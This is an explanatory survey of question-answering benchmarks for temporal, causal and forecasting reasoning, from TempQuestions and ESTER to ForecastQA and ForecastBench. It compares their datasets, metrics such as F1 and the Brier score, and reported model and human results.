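- **Wrong split.** In "where did the pilgrims come from before landing in america?", the software labelled "landing" as a noun. TEQUILA therefore concluded that the second part had no relation and borrowed "come from" from the first part, which made nonsense of the question about the date.
- **Wrong kind of date.** The word-vector comparison sometimes failed to find the right heading. For a footballer, Freebase has dates for awards as well as for joining and leaving clubs.
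- **Wrong period.** TEQUILA sometimes misidentified the time condition in the question or the time scope of a candidate.

Other researchers objected to TEQUILA's design. Kannen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Extraction of Temporal Facts from Textual Resources*, point out that it splits questions using a fixed set of ten signal words. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Framework based Query Generation for Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, raise a more basic objection with the question "Where was John Lennon standing when he was shot?" To answer by comparing dates, a system would need to know every place Lennon ever stood and when. Wikidata's entry for his murder includes the location, the Dakota building in New York, so a system can answer without using any dates. Ding and colleagues built a system that can also use such entries. It reached an F1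 of 41.1 on 255 of the TempQuestions questions, compared with 37.5 for AQQU with TEQUILA. With so few questions, the gap could be partly due to chance.

### The datasets that followed

Freebase was already out of date when TempQuestions appeared. Neelam and colleagues say it closed in 2014, while Saxena and colleagues say active development ended in 2015. Either way, Freebase couldn't have contained Neymar's 2017 transfer, the main example in the TEQUILA paper.

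Neelam and colleagues therefore adapted TempQuestions to Wikidata, which volunteers keep up to date. The 839 questions with answers in Wikidata became **TempQA-WD**. They couldn't simply match old answers to new ones. For "When did Moscow burn?", the answer in Freebase is an event, the fire of 1812, but the answer in Wikidata is the year. Annotators wrote a database query for each question, which can be rerun to update the answer when Wikidata changes.

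The dataset also helps show why systems fail. Neelam and colleagues tested their own system, SYGMA, on 175 questions and gave it the correct result for one step after another. F1 was 0.47 without help, 0.60 with the correct entities and 0.92 with the correct relations. SYGMA mostly failed to find the right facts. Comparing the dates was comparatively easy once it had them. TEQUILA showed a different weakness on the test questions, where its F1 fell from 0.53 on simple questions to 0.40 on medium ones and 0.18 on complex ones, although only 39 questions were complex.

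A thousand questions are too few to train a neural network. *Complex Temporal Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Jia, Pramanik and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger dataset, **TimeQuestions**, drawn from eight general datasets, including the three sources of TempQuestions. Software found about 20,000 candidate questions containing time expressions or signal words. The researchers then removed false positives by hand, checked and corrected the answers, and labelled each question by class. This left 16,181 questions with answers in Wikidata, more than half of them from LC-QuAD 2.0.

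The same paper introduces EXAQT, a system that replaces TEQUILA's rules with trained models. It collects facts related to the question into a small graph, adds dated facts, and uses a neural network to pick an answer from the graph. Its top answer was correct for 56.5% of the test questions, including 62.3% of those with temporal answers, 50.8% of implicit questions and 42.0% of ordinal ones. Finding the facts was again a large part of the problem. The graph contained a correct answer for only 72% of questions, and when it did, EXAQT chose correctly 78% of the time.

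Saxena and colleagues wanted even more training data, and a knowledge base with dated facts. They generated the 410,000 questions in **CronQuestions** from templates such as "Who was the {tail} {type} {head}", which can become "Who was the President of USA before Obama". They started with 30 templates, which people and software reworded into 654, covering only five relations: sports teams, positions, awards, spouses and employers. To stop systems from memorizing answers, they kept the people and things in test questions out of the training questions, except for events such as wars. They acknowledge that the mix of questions is artificial. Kannen and colleagues add that a dataset generated from existing facts can't test what a system does when a fact is missing. Their system looks for missing dates in Wikipedia, which improved its accuracy by about 30% in relative terms.

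CronQuestions records only years. **MultiTQ**, from 2023, has about 500,000 questions that involve days, months and years, and draws on ICEWS05-15, a database of political events. *RTQA* (2025) calls it the largest known dataset of its kind and notes that its questions span more than 3,600 days. About 29% of the test questions need several steps, such as finding the last country that China visited before Mexico. But most facts in MultiTQ have a single date rather than a start and an end, so a system only has to decide whether something came before, after or at the same time. *SCoP* (2026) also uses a dataset with more complex temporal relations, and reports that most existing methods can't easily be adapted to it.

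**TIQ** addresses the shortage of implicit questions with 10,000 of them, such as "Which football club did Messi join after Paris Saint-Germain?" Jia, Christmann and Weikum used software to combine two facts about the same person or thing, taken from Wikidata or from the text and fact boxes of Wikipedia, and a language model to turn the result into a question. One of the odd results is a question about who ran the engineering company Bosch before its revenue reached €78.74 billion, which treats a total for the year as if it were an event. In a sample of 100 questions, 18 no longer had the intended meaning. One of the eight examples in the language model's instructions has the same kind of error, changing "during" to "after".

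The largest of these datasets is ComplexTempQA, which has more than 100 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Gruber, Färber and colleagues (2024) say it is larger than "HOTPOTQA, TORQUE, and TEQUILA", although TEQUILA has no questions of its own.

### Language models with and without a knowledge base

Language models can answer these questions from memory, from retrieved text or from a knowledge base, and scores differ so much between these sources that a result means little without knowing which one the model used. *TCC-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models working from memory with systems that first retrieve facts from the knowledge base. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the first answer was correct.

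| Source of facts | Model or system | MultiTQ | MultiTQ, several steps | TimeQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Memory | GPT-4o mini | 6.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Memory | DeepSeek-Chat | 10.4 | 3.4 | – |
| Memory | ChatGPT | – | – | 45.9 |
| Knowledge base | RTQA | 76.5 | 42.4 | 65.5 |
| Knowledge base | TCC-RAG with LLaMA 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 58.0 | – |
| Knowledge base | TCC-RAG with GPT-4o mini | 81.7 | 64.6 | – |
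| Knowledge base | TCC-RAG with DeepSeek-Chat | 84.7 | 69.1 | 71.0 |

This measure is more lenient than the F1 score used for TEQUILA. For the question about Neymar's teams, a system that ranked Santos first would get a full score even if it left out Barcelona.

Low scores from memory on MultiTQ are weak evidence of how well models reason. Few models are likely to have memorized which official visited Iraq on a given day in 2006, and without the dates they have nothing to compare. On TimeQuestions, which covers presidents, films and footballers, ChatGPT got almost half the answers right from memory. *MemoTime* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that removing the step that retrieves dated evidence lowered its system's accuracy on MultiTQ to 11.2%, about what DeepSeek-Chat achieved from memory.

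TCC-RAG's main innovation is how it finds facts. Like TEQUILA, it works out the date of the event in the question, then looks for facts before or after that date. A language model picks out the people and relations in the question, and TCC-RAG keeps the facts for each combination, such as all of China's visits, in a list sorted by date. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these lists with a search for similar text, accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 69.1% to 12.7%, while accuracy on the rest fell only from 91.1% to 83.7%. A search for similar text can miss facts that are essential because of their dates but have little in common with the question's wording.

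Scores on TimeQuestions are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues found that some of its training questions overlap with the test questions, so a model trained on the dataset may have seen some of the answers. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *EXAQT* page lists a score of 78.1% for an earlier system, TimeR4. When Zhang and colleagues tested TimeR4 with a language model that hadn't been trained on the dataset, it scored 61.7%. The overlap may not account for the whole difference, since they also changed the model. Scores for models answering from memory are uncertain too. The institute's page lists GPT-4 at 30.6%, well below ChatGPT's 45.9%, which is hard to explain unless the tests used different prompts or rules for matching answers.

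Several teams have trained language models as agents that choose what to look up. *Temp-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on about 35,000 questions, 9% of MultiTQ's training set. *TKG-Thinker* (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and reports gains over the best earlier method of 7.6 percentage points on MultiTQ and 7.3 on CronQuestions. On questions with several steps, the gains were 29.7 and 23.5 points. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) argues that free exploration beats "rigid workflows".

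It isn't clear that agents are better. TCC-RAG follows a fixed series of steps and scores 84.7% on MultiTQ, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with Temp-R1 or TKG-Thinker, which had come out months earlier. Some researchers also use only part of a dataset. *STAIR* (2026), for instance, leaves out CronQuestions items that ask for a date, along with some that its software can't convert. These results also don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The DeepSeek model behind TCC-RAG's best scores dates from September 2025.

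The evidence on whether retrieved text helps is mixed. On TIQ, GPT-4 answered 23.6% of questions correctly from memory, and EXAQT, using only Wikidata, answered 23.2%. FAITH, which combines Wikidata with Wikipedia's text, tables and fact boxes, reached 49.1%. TIQ draws on all of these sources except tables, so a system limited to Wikidata was bound to miss many answers. Unlike GPT-4, FAITH also had the advantage of being trained on TIQ's questions.

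In *TEMPO* (2026), which uses a different set of questions, Llama-3-70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without retrieved text. Every retrieval method tested lowered that score, by up to 3.5 points, and giving the model the right documents raised it only to 80.5. The researchers suspect that documents covering only part of the relevant period mislead the model. Another language model graded the answers, so small differences may not be reliable.

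None of these results concern causes, although the name TCC-RAG includes the words "temporal causal chain". Zhang and colleagues explain that they use "causal" for events whose order matters to the question, not in the sense of causal inference. Their main example is the question of who was the first to visit Iraq after the Danish defence ministry. They call Jack Straw's visit on 6 January 2006 "causally essential" to the answer, but the two visits are linked only by their order in time.

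## Questions about causes, conditions and counterfactuals

Dates can show that one event came before another, but not why either happened. To answer a why-question, a system needs either a text that states the reason or general knowledge of cause and effect. *Reading Comprehension with Graph-based Temporal-Casual Reasoning* (Sun, Cheng and Qu, 2018; the misspelling is in the title) presents a system that looks for both the order of events and their causes in a passage.

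### Comparing graphs of events

Their example is a story about Susan's birthday party. Susan hangs up balloons, her friends arrive, she hugs them, and each has a present for her. "Therefore" she is happy and sends them thank-you cards, "so" her friends are happy too. One multiple-choice question asks what Susan did before her friends came, and another asks why she sent the cards. The system answers in five steps:

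1. **Find the events.** A grammar parser identifies each event word, such as "hugged", and who or what was involved.
2. **Link events within a sentence.** The word "before" produces a link in time. "Because" produces a causal link as well as a link in time, since the cause comes first. If no pattern fits, the system labels the link "other".
3. **Link neighbouring sentences.** "Later" and "therefore" work in the same way here. The result is a graph of the whole passage.
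4. **Make a small graph for each option.** For a why-question, the system treats the option as the cause of the event in the question.
5. **Match each small graph to the passage.** The system pairs up similar events and scores the option by how well they match. It forbids pairings that reverse a link, for example by making a cause in one graph a result in the other.

The last step counts against the option that Susan sent the cards because her friends were happy, since in the story the cards made them happy. But this step catches only reversed links, so the rules don't exclude an earlier event that didn't cause the later one. If "Susan hugged her friends" had been an option, the rules would have allowed it because both events match the story and the hug came before the cards, even though the hug isn't why she sent them.

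Sun and colleagues tested the system on RACE, English exam questions for Chinese pupils, and MCTest, stories that a seven-year-old can understand. The system classed 133 of the 1,436 middle-school questions in RACE as temporal or causal and answered 63 of them correctly, while two neural systems answered 58 and 50 correctly. On the two parts of MCTest, it answered 9 of 13 and 12 of 16 questions correctly, while the best competing systems answered 8 and 10.

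The researchers designed the system as an add-on that answers such questions and leaves the rest to an existing system. It raised overall accuracy by 0.35 to 0.91 percentage points on RACE and by 0.34 to 0.84 on MCTest. The smallest gain on RACE was five questions. Without the check for reversed links, the system answered two fewer questions correctly on RACE, two fewer in one part of MCTest and the same number in the other, so reasoning about time and cause made little measurable difference. The researchers attributed 31% of the system's 78 wrong answers to relations that the text leaves implicit, which patterns based on words like "because" can't find.

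### The five relations in ESTER

*ESTER* (Han, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) extends TORQUE's idea of asking about events in ordinary English to relations beyond order in time. Each question belongs to one of five relations, and the answers are phrases from a news passage, not single words.

The example passage is about efforts to pull Albania "back from the brink" during a crisis. Europe supports an aid operation and early elections. In return, the Albanian premier, who is meeting EU officials, promises more dialogue with armed rebels who want to oust President Sali Berisha. The efforts also include sending up to 5,000 troops to improve security while aid comes in.

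| Relation of A to B | Definition, according to the passage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | If A happens, B will definitely happen | What led to the premier's meeting with EU officials? | Europe's plan to get Albania back on its feet |
| Conditional | A helps B happen but may not lead to it | What could be expected to happen following the dispatch of the force? | Pulling Albania back from the brink; getting it back on its feet |
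| Counterfactual | B may happen if A does not | What would happen if Europe didn't support Albania? | The ousting of the president |
| Sub-event | B is a part of A | What did the efforts to pull Albania back include? | Sending the force; bringing in aid; support for the aid operation and elections |
| Coreference | A and B are the same event | What does "pull Albania back from the brink" refer to? | Getting Albania back on its feet |

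The passage answers the conditional question by stating what the troops are for, even though the question is worded like a request for a forecast. The same is true of TORQUE's questions about the future.

The counterfactual answer also comes from a stated aim, in this case the rebels'. The passage doesn't state that European support is keeping the president in office, so a reader has to infer it. In a clearer example from another ESTER passage, rebel Serbs dropped their threat of a boycott after heavy international pressure and the intervention of Serbia's president. The question is what could happen without his intervention, and the answer is a boycott. Both questions are about what an event prevented.

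### Must a cause guarantee its effect?

ESTER's definition of a cause is very strict: read literally, it requires a cause to guarantee its effect. Heavy rain falls on many hillsides without setting off a landslide, so the definition would make the rainfall in the landslide story a condition rather than a cause, even though "set off" is plainly causal.

The phrase "according to the passage" helps by letting a reader take the circumstances as given, so that the rain was enough to guarantee the landslide on that slope on that day. But this standard is too loose, because the circumstances also include the rain. Given those circumstances, the snow guaranteed the landslide too, even if it contributed nothing. To exclude the snow, a reader has to ask whether the landslide would have happened without it.

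That question expresses the counterfactual notion of cause, on which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. It disagrees with ESTER's definition in two kinds of case:

- **Necessary but not sufficient.** The landslide would not have trapped the woman if she had been out. On the counterfactual notion, her being at home is one of the causes. In ESTER it could be a condition at most, since being at home doesn't guarantee getting trapped.
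- **Sufficient but not necessary.** Suppose two neighbours both called the rescuers, and either call was enough to bring them. Each call guarantees the rescue, so ESTER would count both as causes. The rescuers would still have come without the first call, and also without the second, so the simple counterfactual test counts neither.

ESTER's counterfactual questions don't test this notion of cause, because they are about what an event prevented and not about what depended on it.

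Even the causal question about Albania is hard to fit to the definition. Han and colleagues argue that the meeting took place "in return" for Europe's plan, so the plan guaranteed it. But in the passage, "in return" goes with the premier's promise of dialogue, and a plan to help a country doesn't guarantee a meeting. The plan may well be a reason for the meeting, but by the dataset's definitions the relation looks conditional.

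Other datasets distinguish causes from conditions differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *METER* that annotators of the Wikipedia-based dataset MAVEN-ERE distinguished causes, which make an outcome inevitable, from preconditions, which are necessary for it. ESTER's conditional relation is weaker than a precondition, since one event can help another happen without being necessary for it. Scores on "conditions" in the two datasets would therefore measure different things.

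### Writing the questions, and where annotators disagreed

ESTER's passages are longer than TORQUE's, with three or four sentences and at least seven events each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first passed an exam on telling the five relations apart. They then did up to four rounds of trial tasks, and the researchers corrected their mistakes in writing after each round. Of the 70 workers who contributed, 27 reached the larger final tasks.

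For each passage, workers marked events, wrote questions, chose the relation for each question and selected all the answers. Each answer had to contain a marked event and could have at most 12 words. The workers produced 6,018 questions on 1,887 passages. About 43% of the questions are causal, 21% conditional, 16% about sub-events, 13% about coreference and 7% counterfactual. The researchers checked all 1,471 development and test questions and added missing answers, so these questions have, on average, about half an answer more than the training questions.

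Two of the researchers also judged the relation for questions that workers had written. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.794 (this statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance). The disagreements fell mainly into three groups:

- **Causal or conditional.** People differed on how strongly one event led to another, which is what one would expect from a definition that depends on the word "definitely".
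- **Counterfactual or conditional.** Some workers wrote double negatives, such as what will *not* happen if A does *not* happen. The researchers counted these as conditional, because they amount to asking what A helps to bring about.
- **Coreference or sub-event.** Workers sometimes treated two events as the same when the participants, time or place differed.

The kappa may overstate how clear the relations are. Workers wrote their questions with a particular relation in mind, so phrases such as "what caused" or "included" often reveal it. Labelling the relation between two events without such a question would be harder.

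### What a human exact match of 36% means

Han and colleagues used three measures. F1 and exact match work much as on TORQUE, except that F1 compares individual words and exact match compares whole phrases. HIT@1 is the share of questions for which the system's first answer contains a correct event word. These are the 2021 test results, in percent:

| | F1 | HIT@1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
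| Human | 79.6 | 100 | 36.0 |
| UnifiedQA-large, trained to write answers | 63.3 | 83.5 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained to mark words | 66.1 | 63.8 | 15.9 |
| UnifiedQA-large, not trained on ESTER | 48.7 | 66.5 | 9.7 |

The abstract gives 63.3 as the best F1, but RoBERTa's was higher. RoBERTa often marks fragments that overlap with the right answer, which can raise F1 but not exact match. For the boycott question, its answers included "the" and "bs", the end of "serbs".

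Two of the researchers produced the human result by answering 20 questions of each type that they hadn't seen before. Their first answer always contained a correct event, but their full answers matched the reference for only 36% of questions because it is hard to choose the same phrase as someone else. For example, the reference answer to the causal question about Albania is "Europe planned for getting stricken Albania back on to its feet". Someone who leaves out "Europe" has understood the passage equally well but gets an exact match of 0, despite an F1 of 0.95 and a HIT@1 of 1.

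As on TORQUE, having several answers makes an exact match even harder. Test questions have about two answers on average, and a reader with an independent 60% chance of reproducing each of two answers will match both only 36% of the time.

A model could therefore pass the human figure of 36% without understanding causes better than people do, because training on thousands of ESTER answers can teach it where workers usually begin and end a phrase. One experiment suggests how much these habits matter. When the researchers had workers add missing answers to 500 training questions and retrained the model, F1 rose slightly, from 58.7 to 59.3, but exact match fell from 18.8 to 16.9.

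HIT@1 is a better measure of the gap between people and the 2021 systems, though it scores only the first answer. The comparison is also approximate, because the human sample had equal numbers of each question type and the full test set did not. UnifiedQA-large has only 770 million parameters, so these results provide little evidence about current models.

### Causal questions for newer models

Li and colleagues classify causal questions by whether answering them requires a passage, general knowledge or explicit rules. CLadder contains questions of the last kind. One might give the chance that a husband sets an alarm and the chances that it rings if he does or doesn't, then ask whether it is more likely to ring than not. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% on newly generated questions of this type in one configuration, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4.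 *CommonWhy* (2026) tests models on why-questions that combine general knowledge with facts from Wikidata, and reports that even leading reasoning models make frequent errors.

**METER** tests whether models can answer causal questions from a passage. Li and colleagues took pairs of causes and effects from four earlier datasets and showed them to three language models without the passages. They kept only the pairs for which all three models found no causal link, so that models couldn't answer from general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the questions, and annotators edited and filtered them. Each of the 4,145 passages has three five-option questions: what caused an event or resulted from it (discovery), what a new action would lead to (intervention), and what would have happened if the past had been different (counterfactual). The scores below are percentages from tests in which the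 models were given no worked examples.

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |

The models were almost as good as people at finding a cause in the text, even when general knowledge didn't suggest it. They were much worse at working out what would follow from a change. About half of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to counterfactual questions were statements with no basis in the passage. Its most common mistake on discovery questions was choosing a true but irrelevant statement.

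Part of the counterfactual gap may come from the questions. Li and colleagues used only those MAVEN-ERE causes that make their effects inevitable. As the example of the two calls showed, such an effect might still have happened without the cause, so the annotators had to judge from the passage whether it would have. The human score of 91% suggests that the answer is usually clear, although the score is based on a sample of only 100.

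**SemEval-2026 Task 12** (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was a competition in finding the direct causes of events. It provides about 20 news documents per topic, some of them irrelevant, and four possible causes of an event, more than one of which can be correct. The wrong options include later events and background conditions, so a system has to consider both time and cause. One question asks why videos of Shinzo Abe's assassination spread on social media. The correct answer is that a man fired twice at Abe. The suspect's arrest and the gunman's use of a handmade gun are both wrong answers, although the gun might well count as a cause under the counterfactual notion.

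Even people found directness hard to judge. Three annotators rated each candidate as no cause, a moderate cause or a strong cause, and their agreement was only 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. The winning system nevertheless scored 0.95 out of 1. This was possible because Cao and colleagues dropped pairs on which all three annotators differed and used the majority view for the rest, which systems could learn from 1,819 training questions. In a pilot test on 200 questions, GPT-4 scored 0.69 without such training. A high score shows that a system can predict what most annotators call a direct cause, a narrower ability than knowing all the causes.

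**MiGUE-Bench** allows a comparison of temporal and causal questions about similar material. In *From Single- to Cross-Document*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) took events mostly from Chinese news and asked models to choose the relation between two events from four options. They left out pairs joined by explicit words such as "because" or "afterward", and favoured pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong. In a harder task, models had to pick out the longest valid causal chains. The table shows accuracy in percent.

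| | Time, one article | Cause, one article | Time, two articles | Cause, two articles | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.0 | 67.8 | 77.8 | 70.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 66.0 | 63.7 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 55.7 | 21.6 |

When questions drew on a single article, causal questions were only slightly harder than temporal ones, and with about 300 questions of each kind, the differences could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that adding a second article improves performance on temporal questions but lowers it on causal ones. That is true of Gemini 3 Pro, but the other two models in the table did slightly better on causal questions with two articles.

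The scores for finding causes are far below those on METER. The lack of explicit causal words and the deliberate choice of difficult pairs probably explain much of the difference. Some labels may also be wrong. Language models produced them, with 82% accuracy in a check of 100 labels, and people then reviewed the final questions. When the labelling models disagreed, a stronger model such as Claude 4.5 Opus chose the label, which may have contributed to Claude's lead in finding causes.

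**TempoCausal-Bench**, from October 2026, combines time and cause in single questions. In *From Document Layout to Causal Topology*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used five templates to turn 1,500 items from an older set of time-sensitive questions into 6,000 new ones. One template is for questions about which early event triggered a later change and how long the change took to develop. Another is for questions about what would have happened to a scheduled event if an earlier one hadn't occurred, given the rules stated in the text. Two of the five are for questions about time alone, such as how many people met some condition between two events.

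GPT-5.4 scored 28.8% on exact match, but two language models acting as judges accepted 51.3% of its answers. As with ESTER, many answers failed exact match only because they were worded differently. The judged score is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.4 had helped check and correct the reference answers. Either it checks answers much better than it finds them, or some questions have reasonable answers other than the reference.

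The two benchmarks with counterfactual questions also differ in how hard these were for the small model Qwen3-8B. On METER, they were its worst question type, at 51.4%, compared with 86.3% on discovery. On TempoCausal-Bench, they were its best of five types, at 60.4%, compared with 25.1% on tracing a change to its first trigger. METER's questions have five answer options and TempoCausal-Bench's have none, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the reversed ranking is still informative. Both datasets use the term counterfactual reasoning, but applying a rule stated in the text is a different task from working out what depended on what.

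## Forecasting an outcome that the text does not contain

The questions described so far can be answered from a text, a database, or general knowledge. Forecasting questions can't yet be answered this way, and ForecastQA, from 2020, uses a rule about dates to make this distinction.

### The timestamp rule

Each question has a cut-off date, called its timestamp, and a system may read only articles published before it. Jin and colleagues also require that the article that settles the question, which they call the gold article, was published on or after that date. The system must therefore answer as if it were the day before the timestamp. TORQUE's questions about future events don't follow this rule, because the passage names the events that count as correct answers.

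Whether a question requires forecasting depends on when its answer becomes public, not on when the event happens. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The second quarter was already over, but the Office for National Statistics didn't release its estimate until 13 August, so nobody could look up the answer.

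ForecastQA's questions come from a collection of about 510,000 English news articles from 2015 to 2019. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each received a random article from 2019 and imagined that it had just appeared. They had to write a question whose answer people could have guessed, but not known for certain, on any earlier day. The question also had to contain a time phrase such as "in September 2019". The workers gave the answer and the sentence that supported it, and for multiple-choice questions they also wrote three wrong options.

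Each question's timestamp was initially the first day of the month in which its gold article appeared. Three other workers then reviewed the question and could pick a different date, and Jin and colleagues used the earliest date picked. The finished dataset has 218 different timestamps, all from 2019, so the reviewers must have changed many of the initial dates.

The reviewers also judged whether someone in the past could have made an educated guess, and whether they could have known the answer for certain from earlier articles or general knowledge. A question stayed in only if most reviewers answered yes to the first and no to the second. This check removed 31% of the questions. The final dataset has 10,392 questions: 5,903 yes-no and 4,489 with four options.

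Some ForecastQA questions barely need a forecast. One asks which wild animal people will find on North Carolina's Outer Banks in September 2019, and an earlier article describes a bill to protect the wild horses there. Another asks which artist will have a single called "You Need to Calm Down" in August 2019, but Taylor Swift had already released it in June. A good search is enough to answer both, so a ForecastQA score partly reflects search ability.

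### One article, two questions

An article from 1 January 2019 discusses why Japan and South Korea "just can't get along". It describes them as among each other's biggest trading partners, but adds that anger, reproach and exasperation mark their relations "time and again". A reading question on this article might be "Which country is one of Japan's biggest trading partners?" ForecastQA's question is "Who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019?" The options are South Korea, South Africa, Syria and Portugal, and the recorded answer is South Korea.

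| Step | Reading question | Forecasting question |
|---|---|---|
| Find the article | Usually supplied | Search all earlier articles |
| Connect Seoul with South Korea and Tokyo with Japan | Needed | Needed |
| Understand that the two are major trading partners | Needed, and gives the answer | Needed |
| Judge whether the anger will damage trade | – | Needed |
| Judge whether this will happen by August, and whether it is likelier than the other options | – | Needed |

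The reader can stop after the third step, but the forecaster still has to predict an outcome that the article doesn't contain. The evidence is mixed. Recurring anger makes a break more likely, but the same words imply that trade has continued despite such anger before.

The answer options make this forecast much easier than it looks. The question presupposes that some country will drop Japan, and South Korea is the only option the article mentions, so a system could answer correctly by matching names. The yes-no question "Will South Korea drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019?" would remove that clue, and a sensible forecaster in January would probably have thought the event unlikely.

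| | Reading comprehension | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer lies | In the passage | In information that comes out later |
| What makes it correct | What the passage states or implies, even if the passage is mistaken | What happens, according to a later source |
| Is certainty possible? | Usually, if the passage is clear | No, only a well-founded probability |
| Usual scores | Exact match, F1, accuracy | Accuracy, Brier score |

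A wrong answer to a clear reading question is always an error, but a sensible forecast can turn out wrong, since one in ten events with a true probability of 90% won't happen. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one therefore takes many questions.

### The Brier score

Under accuracy, a forecast of 51% for the right answer counts the same as one of 99%. The Brier score also takes confidence into account. For each option, one subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't, then squares the result. The score for a question is the sum over its options, and the score for a system is the average over all questions. Scores range from 0, the best, to 2, the worst.

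| Forecast for South Korea | For each other option | Score if South Korea is correct | Score if Portugal is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the second row, for example, the score if South Korea is the correct answer is (0.7 − 1)² + 3 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12.

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone thinks a "yes" is 70% likely. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

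Many newer benchmarks have only yes-no questions and square only the error on "yes". This halves every score, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. The ForecastBench scores below use this version and are comparable with ForecastQA's only if doubled.

### Results from 2020

Jin and colleagues tested versions of BERT on their questions, with and without ten earlier articles found by keyword search.

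| | Accuracy, % | Brier score | Brier score, yes-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, question only | 57.6 | 0.543 | 0.447 |
| BERT-large with ten articles | 59.1 | 0.563 | 0.483 |
| BERT-large, both methods combined | 60.1 | 0.589 | 0.537 |
| People with the same ten articles | 71.2 | – | – |
| People with Google Search | 79.4 | – | – |

The articles raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and made the Brier score slightly worse. The most accurate model answered 70.3% of yes-no questions correctly. Its Brier score on them was still worse than the 0.5 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time, so it must have been far too confident when it was wrong.

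People were 19 points more accurate than the best model when they could search for any article from before the timestamp, but only 11 points more accurate when they had the same ten articles as the model. The people were seven computer science graduate students who answered 150 questions, with a majority vote deciding each answer.

### Predicting relations between countries

*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the forecaster, a language model, tools instead of a fixed set of articles. Each of the 705 test queries names two countries and a date in November 2023, and the model has to predict what kinds of event will occur between them, using a standard list of categories such as "express intent to meet or negotiate". The format resembles a TORQUE triplet with a gap, but the missing part is what one country will do towards the other. The model writes code to search a database of earlier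 events and news, reads the results, and repeats this until it's ready to answer.

The best F1 on detailed categories was 29.6%, which is attributed to GPT-4o in the introduction but to GPT-3.5 in the description of the experiment. The score was 26.9% with event records but no news. It was 5.4% with news but no event records, lower than the 10.5% the model got by reasoning step by step without any tools.

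One case suggests why news can mislead a forecasting system. News articles reported that Australia's leader had visited China and agreed to ease tensions, so the system predicted diplomatic cooperation for 18 November 2023. The recorded events were disapproval and accusation, in line with the countries' long-standing tensions. The system interpreted the news correctly but gave it too much weight relative to the longer record.

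### When a forecast becomes a memory

ForecastQA's outcomes date from 2019 and MIRAI's from 2023. A language model trained later has probably read about many of them, so the questions partly test its memory. Withholding later articles doesn't prevent this. Jin and colleagues left newer models such as RoBERTa out of their main tests for this reason. Their human forecasters had the same problem. The researchers told them to skip any question if they couldn't set aside what they knew, and the forecasters skipped 28.3% on average.

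Outcomes can also leak through search results. Wang and colleagues explain that an old web address may now lead to updated text, and that a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. A filter can also cause a leak if it knows the answer. In another benchmark, the filter withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination because it matched the outcome. Wang and colleagues therefore used a language model that judged each page's date without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld 16.0% of about 300,000 pages. In a second, more thorough review of 3,087 pages, they found 14 that had passed despite disclosing later information.

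Because of such leaks, *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses skepticism about claims that language models beat top forecasters when those claims are based on questions with known outcomes.

Live benchmarks avoid contamination from training data by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group, says this is why training data can't contaminate results on ForecastBench. The benchmark continually draws new questions from two sources. Its "market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Software generates its "dataset questions" from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

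The drawback is that researchers may have to wait weeks or months for a score. Systems tested at different times also answer different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### How the systems of 2026 compare with experts

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments, had a better score of 0.081. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

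The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

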